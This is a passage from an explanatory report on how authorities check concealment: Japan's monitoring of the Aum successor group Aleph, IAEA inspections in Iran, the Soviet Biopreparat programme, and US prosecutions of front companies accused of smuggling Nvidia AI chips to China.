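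The Commission's *Summary of the Decision* (2024) also requires the group to report every profit-making business it effectively runs, under whatever name, along with the manager, the members who work there and where the account books are kept. The group must also report who runs its websites, which members are monks and what ranks they hold. In the early 1990s, an honest declaration of this kind would have linked the trading companies to Aum.

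### What Aleph leaves out

The Commission found that Aleph had omitted much of the required information from its reports of February and May 2026. According to its *Summary of the Decision* (2026), Aleph had failed to report

- Matsumoto's second son and his wife, both of whom the Commission considered officers and members;
- members under 20, lay members and the ranks of monks;
- three sites that it used;
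- eight businesses that it ran in substance, and at least ten bank accounts.

According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the Commission accepted that the son had passed instructions on staffing and accounts to senior members without revealing his position, and that Matsumoto's widow had managed money sent by the group. This is the same problem as the undisclosed controller of the two London company agents. A chart in the Justice Ministry's *Request for Recurrence-Prevention Measures* (2025) dates some of the omissions to reports filed in 2020 and others to 2021.

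The son disputes the Commission's central allegation that he helps run Aleph and that the group has concealed his role. He has sued the government for damages over an attempted inspection of his apartment, and told the court in a statement, "I have never been a member of Aleph", according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026). He also said he did not believe in Aum. If he is right, officials tried to search a private home because of who his father was.

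The agency has long accused Aleph of also recruiting under other names, through yoga classes and study groups, without saying who runs them. Such a class is a front even if it really teaches yoga. Someone who joins may know the teacher for months before hearing of Aleph. Newcomers cannot learn of the connection from a quarterly report that omits the class.

### Restrictions since 2023

If a group's omissions make its danger hard to assess, the Commission can restrict it for up to six months at a time. The agency first requested restrictions in October 2021 but withdrew the request when Aleph submitted a report, according to the agency's *Summary of the Eighth Renewal Request* (2023). The threat of restrictions had prompted Aleph to report, but the report was incomplete. The agency applied again, and the Commission imposed the first restrictions from 21 March 2023. The Commission has issued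 eight consecutive orders, the last of which runs until March 2027.

The current order bars Aleph from using all or part of 15 sites and from accepting any gift of money or property, including religious offerings. The rule on sites exempts premises used only as homes. Members who break such an order risk up to two years in prison or a fine of up to a million yen, according to the agency's *Summary of the Decision on Recurrence-Prevention Measures* (2025). In July 2025 the agency also asked the Commission to bar Aleph from acquiring or renting property in specified areas, but the order that September did not include this ban.

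To issue these orders, the Commission must find that Aleph withheld required information, that this made the danger hard to assess, and that restrictions are necessary to prevent another mass murder. It does not have to prove that Aleph is planning violence. An unreported bank account is much easier to prove than a hidden plot, just as the Cup Trust's failure to answer the tax authority was easier to prove than its founder's real purpose.

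Aleph may have other reasons for hiding money. In 2020 the Supreme Court left in place an order for it to pay about a billion yen to an organisation that supports Aum's victims, which gives it an obvious motive to conceal bank accounts and businesses whether or not it is dangerous. The omissions are therefore strong evidence of dishonesty but weaker evidence that Aleph is seeking weapons.

Aleph challenged the first restrictions in court but failed to have them suspended while the case was pending (*Application for Stay of Execution*). It also claimed a million yen in damages, arguing that the order was unlawful, but the court dismissed that claim on 17 December 2024 (*Action to Revoke Recurrence-Prevention Measures*, 2024). Aleph did not attend the Commission's hearing on the latest order in August 2026.

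### What inspections can verify

The agency inspected the group's premises 106 times between the January 2024 renewal and the end of October 2026, or about once every ten days. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes a recent inspection of an Aleph site in Yokohama, the 27th at that site. Nine officers spent more than seven hours inside and found many photographs of Matsumoto and materials containing his sermons.

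Such visits can show what is in a known building on a given day. A weapons plant on the scale of Aum's would be difficult to keep in premises that officers regularly enter, and the published reasons for the 2026 restrictions mention no weapons or production equipment. This offers some reassurance about the known sites, but less about the group as a whole, because it had left three sites out of its reports.

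Inspectors also get little help from members. The Justice Ministry's *Review and Prospects of Internal and External Situations* describes people who ignore questions, say they have no duty to answer, film the officers or are slow to open the door. The Commission acknowledged in its *Statement* (2026) that inspections and voluntary inquiries could not accurately measure the danger, and that complete reporting mattered most. The law therefore depends heavily on information from the group it was written to control.

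The restrictions may even make the group harder to inspect. The Justice Ministry says Aleph has responded to them by holding activities away from its closed sites. Officers know where the permanent halls are, but they may not hear of a meeting in a borrowed room until it is over.

On 2 November 2026 the agency applied for a ninth renewal of surveillance, because the current period ends on 31 January 2027. It also asked the Commission to make the group report how it receives money and other benefits. This requirement would help officials find undeclared income only if Aleph answered truthfully or officials could check its answers against bank records.

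### The cost to believers

Members of a group under surveillance have less privacy than other Japanese believers. The group must give the state their names and religious ranks, and officers inspect its books and pictures. Since 2023 Aleph's members have also been barred from using places where they used to gather and from making offerings to the group. These measures apply to members born after 1995 as well as to those who joined before the attacks.

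Critics called the 1999 law a step towards fascism, and lawyers for the group said the agency's evidence of danger was extremely sloppy. The government's best answer is that Aum killed people while it had the protections of a registered religion, and that its successors still revere the man who ordered the killings. Surveillance also serves the people who live nearby. The agency passed findings to 22 local authorities in the latest period, and victims and residents have repeatedly asked for the controls to continue. The Commission cited residents' fear in its *Statement* (2024) renewing surveillance, but that fear, though understandable, is not evidence of what the group is doing.

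Aleph displays Matsumoto's portrait, which the agency treats as evidence of devotion to him. Hikari no Wa says it has broken with him, but the agency accuses it of "hiding Asahara" to escape surveillance. As evidence, the agency cites Buddhist images that it says represent him and pilgrimages to places associated with him. The Tokyo District Court cancelled the surveillance of Hikari no Wa in 2017, but the Tokyo High Court reversed that decision in 2019. If officials treat both displaying and removing the founder's picture as signs of loyalty, a group that has really changed has no clear way to prove it.

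## Weapons work under civilian names in Iran and the Soviet Union

In 1991 nuclear inspectors learned that Iraq, like Aleph, had left sites out of its reports, and changed their methods as a result. In 2003 they asked to see Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and eight months later Iran admitted testing uranium centrifuges there. The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Most of what outsiders know about that programme came from people who had worked in it.

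Iran belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectors.

### Correct and complete declarations

An NPT member without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that inspectors verify both that the declaration is correct, meaning that the country has not diverted the material it declared, and that it is complete, meaning that the country has left nothing out. If a country declares one store containing 100 kg of uranium, an inspector can check that figure by weighing the uranium,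 but to verify completeness, someone has to establish that there is no second store.

Until 1991, inspectors in practice checked only the correctness of countries' declarations (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). The rules encouraged this. According to *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), the standard safeguards agreement limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities because some of the countries that negotiated it feared industrial espionage. The system's designers also assumed that few countries could afford a secret nuclear industry and that others would easily detect one.

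Iraq proved them wrong by building major parts of its weapons programme far from any declared site. Other parts were on declared sites, in buildings that inspectors had walked past because they had no right to enter. The first sign that Iraq had enriched uranium came from microscopic particles on the clothes of hostages it had held.

The agency arguably had the power to look for undeclared material all along. The countries that drafted the standard agreement had rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material a country reported, and the agency's board confirmed the wider power between 1991 and 1993. The agency could also request a special inspection anywhere in a country whose explanations it found inadequate. But by about 2008, when the DFAT paper appeared, it had done so only once to investigate a suspected undeclared activity, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea did not let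 the inspectors in.

In May 1997 the board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each country concludes separately with the agency. It gave inspectors a more routine way to look for what a country had left out:

- Countries must report much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and nuclear-related imports and exports.
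- Inspectors may go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, at two hours' notice or less if they are already there for an inspection. With 24 hours' notice they may also visit other places about which they have an unresolved question.
- They may take environmental samples at places the country has not declared.

Even with these powers, inspectors cannot search a whole country. The DFAT paper argues that they need information about a particular location, from their own analysis or from somebody else, and that stronger rights of access would help little without it.

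### Kalaye Electric

In August 2002 the media reported that Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz. When the IAEA's director general visited in February 2003, Iran declared two plants there for enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope used in reactor fuel and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. Iran planned to enrich the uranium with centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas.

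On 20 February, just before the visit, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicly named Kalaye Electric as another site. According to Iran Watch's *Kalaye Electric*, Iran responded that the site was a watch factory that also made a few centrifuge components. The IAEA's director general, who called it simply a workshop, described what followed in three reports to the board, all titled *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) and dated 6 June, 26 August and 10 November.

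| 2003 | The agency | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| February | Asks to visit Kalaye and take environmental samples | Declines, saying that only an Additional Protocol would oblige it to agree |
| March | Visits part of the site | Keeps one building closed, saying it is used for storage and no keys are available |
| May | Repeats its request on 5 May and sees the whole workshop | Does not yet allow samples |
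| 10–13 July | Asks again for samples | Refuses |
| 9–12 August | Takes samples and notices "considerable modification" of the premises since March | Says it is turning a storage facility into a laboratory |
| 16 September | Reports particles of enriched uranium that do not match Iran's declared stock | Attributes them to contaminated parts bought abroad |
| Early October | Seeks to inspect the centrifuges from Kalaye | Says it has scrapped them |
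| 21 October | | Admits testing centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium |
| 30–31 October | Examines the centrifuges | Produces them from storage |

Iran had some legal basis for its first refusal. It had not yet accepted an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA acknowledged that a workshop making centrifuge parts was not a nuclear facility that Iran had to declare. The IAEA based its request to visit on Iran's stated policy of transparency. If Iran had put uranium into the centrifuges at Kalaye, however, it should have declared both the tests and the site.

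Environmental sampling could help answer that question. Inspectors wipe surfaces, and a laboratory measures the uranium in the particles they collect. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, so a particle with a higher proportion must have come from an enrichment plant somewhere, and analysts can compare it with the material a country has declared. Removing every particle is much harder than removing machines and repainting walls, which a country can do in six months. The IAEA had warned in August that the renovation might make the samples less accurate, but the samples still contained both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium.

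Inspectors also had evidence besides the samples. In 1991 Iran had imported 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride without telling the agency. In March 2003 inspectors found that one of the cylinders holding it was lighter than Iran had declared. Iranian officials said that 1.9 kg had escaped through leaking valves, and later suggested that summer heat of up to 55°C had contributed. The agency's centrifuge experts visited in June and concluded that Iran could not have reached the level of technology at Natanz using only published information and computer simulations, without testing the machines with gas.

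Iran revised its account as this evidence accumulated. In February officials said that Iranian engineers had started the programme in 1997 from published information and had used no nuclear material. In August they said it had started in 1985, that a foreign intermediary had supplied drawings around 1987, and that Iran had obtained about 2,000 components and some subassemblies from abroad. By then they needed a foreign source to explain enriched particles found at Natanz, so they could no longer claim that the programme was homemade. They still denied testing centrifuges with gas. In October they admitted they had used the missing 1.9 kg in tests at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002 and had enriched uranium to 1.2%.

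The particles alone did not prove that Iran had enriched uranium at Kalaye, because contaminated parts could have left them in a workshop where nobody had run a centrifuge. Iran kept giving this explanation for the highly enriched uranium, and it was plausible. In the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*, diplomats said that inspectors were confident the parts had come from Pakistan through the scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, but that Pakistan had refused to supply samples for comparison. Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* quotes the agency's finding of particles enriched to 36% in one room at Kalaye, far above the 1.2% Iran had admitted producing. The samples did show that Iran's declarations could not explain what was in the building. Together with the missing gas and the experts' judgment, they left Iran with few explanations other than the one it eventually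 gave.

The IAEA reported in November 2003 that it had no evidence to date linking the undeclared work to a nuclear weapons programme, but needed more time before it could conclude that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote in his October letter that Iran had kept the work secret for fear that full disclosure would lead to more sanctions. Whatever Iran's motive, the agency found that it had concealed many of its nuclear activities and breached its safeguards agreement.

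Iran said in November that it would follow the Additional Protocol before it took effect. In January 2004 inspectors returned to Kalaye under the protocol's access rules, according to the IAEA (2004). But Iran's admissions about one workshop could not prove that there were no others. In its statement for 2006, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the agency concluded that Iran's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities, but it had been unable to make progress on whether Iran's declarations were complete.

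### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union began building Biopreparat soon after the Biological Weapons Convention was agreed. Officially, it was a civilian enterprise that developed and made pharmaceuticals. The British journalist Mark Urban reports in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993) that a general set up its research institutes in 1973 to continue work that the convention banned. By the 1980s Biopreparat had some 25,000 employees.

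Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western experts suspected a leak and were eventually proved right, but they could not show it at the time because people also catch anthrax naturally from infected animals.

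Vladimir Pasechnik gave the first detailed account from inside the programme after defecting in October 1989 during a business trip to Britain. He had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, now St Petersburg, which the authorities had invited him to head in 1975. Pasechnik told Urban that nobody had ever directly explained what the institute was for, and that he had worked out the programme's aims from top-secret documents sent to him. He learned only after defecting that the work violated a treaty.

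According to Pasechnik's obituary in The Guardian (2001), British officials knew little about him and at first treated his information with caution. British and American leaders nevertheless raised it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Urban reports that Gorbachev denied any offensive research and, until the failed coup of August 1991, answered further complaints by saying he would look into them. Urban doubted that Gorbachev could have remained uninformed after so many complaints. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) introduces translations of internal Soviet papers that record top leaders debating how to handle the cover-up.

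In January 1991, American and British experts secretly toured Soviet institutes, including the All-Union Research Institute of Applied Microbiology at Obolensk, south of Moscow. Its official task was to develop ways to prevent, diagnose and treat dangerous diseases. Newsweek's *Planning a Plague* reports that the visitors saw test chambers there that did not fit this description, including one reinforced for explosions. This confirmed what the visitors already believed from intelligence. Soviet officials conceded nothing, and the work continued.

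In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's chief scientist, arrived in the United States and supported Pasechnik's account. In April of that year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the offensive programme and banned further work. Some months later, in a declaration to the United Nations, Russia confirmed that the research had taken place at Leningrad, Obolensk and elsewhere, and asserted that all of it had stopped on the day of Yeltsin's decree.

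Britain and the United States were not convinced that the work had stopped. In August 1992 their foreign ministers wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that some of it seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. A few weeks later the three countries agreed to allow inspections of suspected sites. When Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute that December, its new director told him that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons, although the director's government had told the United Nations otherwise. One of the scientists whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

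The official account changed again after Vladimir Putin became president. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that senior officials then said the programme had been strictly defensive and had broken no international law. A later government can therefore withdraw an admission, and outsiders have few official documents with which to contradict it. Zilinskas wrote that all the Soviet documents on the offensive programme remained classified. This is an overstatement, because the National Security Archive had posted some papers six years earlier, but those papers concern the cover-up in the programme's last years.

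### Why visits settled less in biology

Medical and weapons laboratories need much of the same equipment and expertise, so what inspectors find in a biotechnology plant may be inconclusive, as openDemocracy explains. Many of the goods that Aum's companies bought were dual-use in the same way. The convention also permits research into defences against biological weapons. A test chamber at Obolensk was suspicious in an institute that claimed to work on medicine, but officials could still say it was for studying protection.

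Sampling would have helped less at Pasechnik's institute than it did in Tehran. Enriched uranium does not occur in nature, and Iran had to declare its uranium, so the agency could compare each particle with the declaration. Dangerous bacteria occur naturally, and a medical institute has good reasons to keep them. Pasechnik's institute was also in the middle of a city, so for safety it worked with harmless strains of the kind used in vaccines. An inspector who sampled its benches might have found nothing that contradicted its civilian description.

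Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty when they can only look and not take samples, as happened at a laser laboratory in Iran. On 12 August 2003 they visited Lashkar Ab'ad, where officials said that earlier work had been on laser fusion and spectroscopy. The inspectors saw no activity directly related to enrichment. They requested samples that month, but Iran did not let them take any until 6 October. In October Iran admitted that it had set up a pilot plant there in 2000 to enrich uranium with lasers, had run experiments until early 2003, and had dismantled the equipment that May.

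Weapons research at Biopreparat differed from medicine mostly in what the managers had ordered and why. That information was in secret documents and in people's memories. But witnesses may exaggerate to please the country that takes them in, and they can describe only what they were in a position to know. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the country's leaders made decisions about the programme. Because of these limits, it mattered a great deal that Alibekov, who had held a more senior post than Pasechnik, supported the same central claim.

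Iran's case also depended on people. An opposition group publicly named the workshop, and in the autumn of 2003 inspectors interviewed the man who had led the centrifuge research from 1992 to 2001, who showed them his personal notebooks. But in Iran inspectors could test what these people said against particles and missing gas. An opposition group has a motive to accuse its government, but that mattered less once a laboratory could check the accusation. Inspectors did not confirm every tip. After public reports of enrichment at an industrial complex in Kolahdouz, in western Tehran, they visited three locations there in October 2003, found no sign of such work and took samples.

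### What made checking possible

A right of access was useful only if inspectors could exercise it in time. The agency took its first sample at Kalaye nearly six months after its first request. Under the Additional Protocol it could have visited with 24 hours' notice, which the countries that negotiated the notice period believed was too short for a government to remove all the evidence. In the Soviet Union no treaty gave foreigners a right to enter. The visits of January 1991 required Soviet consent, and the inspections agreed in 1992 depended on a separate arrangement among three governments.

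Inspectors also needed a measurable trace that legitimate work would not leave. And they needed somebody to tell them where to look, because Kalaye was one workshop in a very large city. Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years before it acknowledged the full history in 2003, and routine inspections of its declared facilities had not exposed the programme in that time.

The last requirement was that refusal should have consequences. On 12 September 2003 the IAEA's board gave Iran until the end of October to correct its failures and cooperate fully. Four days later the agency presented the results from Kalaye. The two events were so close together that it is hard to say which did more to produce Iran's letter of 21 October, but without a deadline Iran might have responded to the results with only another explanation. The dispute eventually reached the UN Security Council, which has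 the power to impose sanctions. A Council document reproduces the agency's reports on Iran (UN Security Council, 2006).

Western governments had much less leverage over Biopreparat. Douglas Hogg, a British foreign office minister, told Urban that their options against a state suspected of making biological weapons were "limited". Countries later tried to add verification to the convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected both the draft protocol and the format of the negotiations (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, 2002). The US government said it feared the effects of intrusive inspections. Inspectors who enter an honest drug company's laboratory, for example, may learn its trade secrets. The same worry about espionage had restricted nuclear inspections thirty years earlier. In BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC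 Review Conference 2011* (2011), the verification research group VERTIC still described verification as a "missing component" of the ban.

Both treaties imposed duties on states, not companies. Iran was required to declare the tests to the IAEA and did not, but Kalaye Electric had no obligation of its own to the agency. Biopreparat's institutes owed nothing directly to the convention's other members, who had to complain to Moscow. The Russian foreign ministry also struggled to get answers. Its deputy minister, Gregory Berdennikov, admitted to Urban that he did not really know what was going on in Biopreparat: "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

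A government checking a private company on its own territory is in a stronger position. It can pass a law letting officials enter, as Japan did for groups like Aleph, and it can fine or close a company that refuses. Those powers would have helped little against Kalaye or Biopreparat, because each did secret work for the state that would have had to inspect it.

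## Front companies that bought AI chips

American officials can search a company in Florida or Texas and prosecute its owners. They have used these powers against companies accused of buying advanced AI chips and sending them to China. One company had the name of an estate agency, and another had done no business for ten years. In most of these cases a seller asked who would use the chips and got a false answer.

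### Why the chips need a licence

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. AI companies use very large numbers of them to train models. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, including the A100, H100, H200 and B200. They are dual-use, since a chip that trains a chatbot can also run a weapons simulation. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began to require licences for exporting advanced GPUs to China. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) summarises the reasons prosecutors gave in one indictment, which were that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to use AI to modernise its armed forces, design and test weapons of mass destruction, and carry out surveillance.

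People disagree about how much smuggled chips matter. A spokesperson for Nvidia told The Wire China that China had more than enough chips of its own for military purposes. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told the same publication that the quantities were probably too small to train the most advanced models, but that the chips might still reach research institutes or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters. The policy also shifted in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Prosecutors announced a case about smuggling H200s there on the same day.

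Until November 2026, a seller could ship the same chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. The seller therefore had to find out who would finally use them, because a buyer in Singapore might be acting for one in Shenzhen. Sellers often ask the buyer to sign a statement naming this end user, and then make their own enquiries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issues guidance on knowing one's customer and on red flags, warning signs that a seller should resolve before shipping. BIS can also send an officer later to check whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be.

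The signed statement is the weakest of these checks. According to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026), Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a Californian company in October 2023, claiming to represent a Thai business. He certified that they were not for China and paid more than $20 million of the roughly $170 million price. The order failed because the chip manufacturer could not verify a legitimate end user in Thailand. He tried again in April 2024 through a second Thai company, with a new certificate, and that sale also fell through. In March 2026 prosecutors charged him and two others with conspiracy, but they have not yet proved the charge. If the allegations are true, the certificates were worthless, but the manufacturer's check on the end user stopped the first order even after $20 million had been paid.

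### Janford Realtor

Janford Realtor, LLC, of Tampa, Florida, had the name of an estate agency, but the Justice Department says it was never involved in a real-estate transaction. Prosecutors allege that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, and two other men used it as a front between September 2023 and November 2025 to buy Nvidia GPUs and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

According to the indictment described in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025), Ho, Li and Jing Chen found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and another American company. Their suppliers allegedly included Brian Raymond, who owned an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products.

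The indictment covers four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, wrote that the H200s had reached China, but the Justice Department lists them as intercepted and is seeking their forfeiture. Prosecutors say wire transfers from China worth more than $3.89 million paid for the scheme. Maruccia reports that Raymond's company received about $2 million from Janford.

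Officers arrested all four men on 19 November 2025. The table gives the charges announced the next day. Each man also faces one count of conspiring to break the export-control law and one of conspiring to launder money.

| Defendant | Alleged role | Export-control counts | Smuggling counts | Money-laundering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hon Ning Ho | Co-owner of Janford | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Brian Raymond | Supplier | 2 | 1 | 7 |
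| Cham Li | Co-owner of Janford | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jing Chen | Found customers in China | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These are accusations, and the men are presumed innocent. More than a year later, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still described Janford's role as an allegation by prosecutors.

A supplier has an obvious reason to ask why a realtor is ordering supercomputers. The name alone proves little, because a realtor may lawfully start dealing in computers, and Janford's owners could have signed Britain's lawful-purpose statement as easily as anyone else. The lack of any property deals is better evidence, and the money from China is better still. The check also depends on the supplier wanting to know the answer. If Raymond took part in the scheme, as prosecutors allege, he was responsible for checking some of these orders and already knew where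 the chips were going.

### Hao Global

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global LLC, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hao Global paid $53 million for chips and that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth reached China. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

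Hsu had founded Hao Global in November 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, when he began using a vacant office suite to buy chips. The company was by then nearly ten years old on paper, which may have made it look more respectable than a new one. In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US attorney Nicholas Ganjei calls it a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". A shell that orders $160 million of hardware must be spending somebody else's money, so a seller has good reason to ask where the money comes from. More than $50 million of Hao Global's came by wire from China.

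The seller was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court papers. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The chips travelled from North Carolina through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong with little difficulty.

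The second customer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 2,400 GPUs priced at $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user, which was also false. The ownership record listed Wang Lei as Fortune Global's sole owner. But as with the London company agents, the clues to who was in control came from outside that record. The Wire China found that someone had set up Fortune Global's website with an email address belonging to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and that one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described it in regulatory filings as Shengda's subsidiary. Shengda did not respond to the reporters' questions.

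Lenovo said that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and nothing in the court papers indicates that it took part in the smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence. Visiting Hao Global's office or contacting the Thai company would have cost very little compared with a $55.6 million order. The assurances were still useful afterwards, because Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence and could hardly claim not to know the rule. Care International's tax forms helped its prosecutors in a similar way.

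BIS agents stopped the first part of the second order in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. That May, somebody told investigators about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent and then removed goods worth more than $30 million. The people waiting for the chips apparently thought thieves had taken them. A person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return, and an associate wired the money to a government-controlled account.

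Prosecutors charged two more men over these events. They accuse Fanyue Gong of directing workers who disguised the chips before export. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, of organising people to inspect the chips. Both men have pleaded not guilty, and Hsu's plea does not prove the charges against them.

### The servers in three warehouses

A seller that suspects a buyer can ask to see the goods. Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, did so in August 2025, and its compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers in the buyer's warehouses. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

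In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiracy over servers bought by a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say it passed servers on to customers in China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

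*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says the company's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds and weaken the audits. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) said that the compliance team apparently had not detected the scheme, which is a little unfair, because somebody had noticed a red flag but two people with an interest in the sales could interfere with the response. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw was senior vice-president for business development and that Company-1 was already the manufacturer's eleventh-largest customer in its 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million in revenue.

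Two audits failed, if the indictment is right. Chang had allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor to carry out the first, in late 2024. The second, in August 2025, was meant to be more rigorous and covered three warehouses. Gerut reports the allegation that the compliance employee was elsewhere during it, being entertained at the buyer's expense. The physical count was the check that failed. Counting boxes or casings can establish how many there are, but not whether they contain working servers or are the ones the manufacturer sold.

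A better inspection would have tested some of the machines. If one in ten units in a warehouse were a replica, an inspector who tried to run 30 picked at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If nearly all were replicas, testing two or three would be enough. Testing takes more effort than counting, because these servers need far more electricity than an ordinary warehouse socket supplies, but an inspector could have a few taken to a data centre. The inspector could also have asked when and where the company planned to run the more than 2,000 servers it had in warehouses, since a company that buys scarce and expensive servers for its own use would normally want to run them.

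In December 2025 BIS sent its own officer to check the same buyer's servers. Prosecutors allege that Sun helped present replicas again and gave the officer false answers while claiming to work for the buyer's lawyers. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. The Justice Department describes an attempt to pass this inspection, so it is unclear whether the officer was deceived. Investigators also had encrypted messages about order quantities, destinations in China and how to hide the scheme from the compliance team. The footage and messages are much stronger evidence than the count because they bear directly on what the men knew.

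In the autumn of 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

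Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. EconoTimes gives 3 May 2027 as his next court date. Chang remains at large. Sun's plea settles his guilt, but prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew and did. A broker hoping for a lighter sentence has a reason to blame others, so the messages may matter more than Sun's testimony.

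Supermicro is not a defendant in the case, and said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has dismissed several employees after an independent investigation, and that shareholders are suing it for allegedly concealing its dependence on illicit sales. In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, and paid a $150,000 fine. It had set up an export-control programme before prosecutors brought those charges. Such a programme, like an organisation's stated purpose, depends on whether the people in charge follow it.

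### What gave the companies away

Earthmade Computer Inc., near Los Angeles, had a name that suited its business. Officers arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* reports that he allegedly sold more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China, including to its government, while naming users in Malaysia and Singapore. Prosecutors cite an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but soon afterwards an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official to say all 27 had gone to China. Bank records allegedly show that two Malaysian shipment companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. Lui faces two counts of conspiracy and one of smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested,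 faces up to 20 years in prison*.

| Company | Name or stated purpose | Evidence against it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Estate agency | No property deals; payments from China | Charges against four men |
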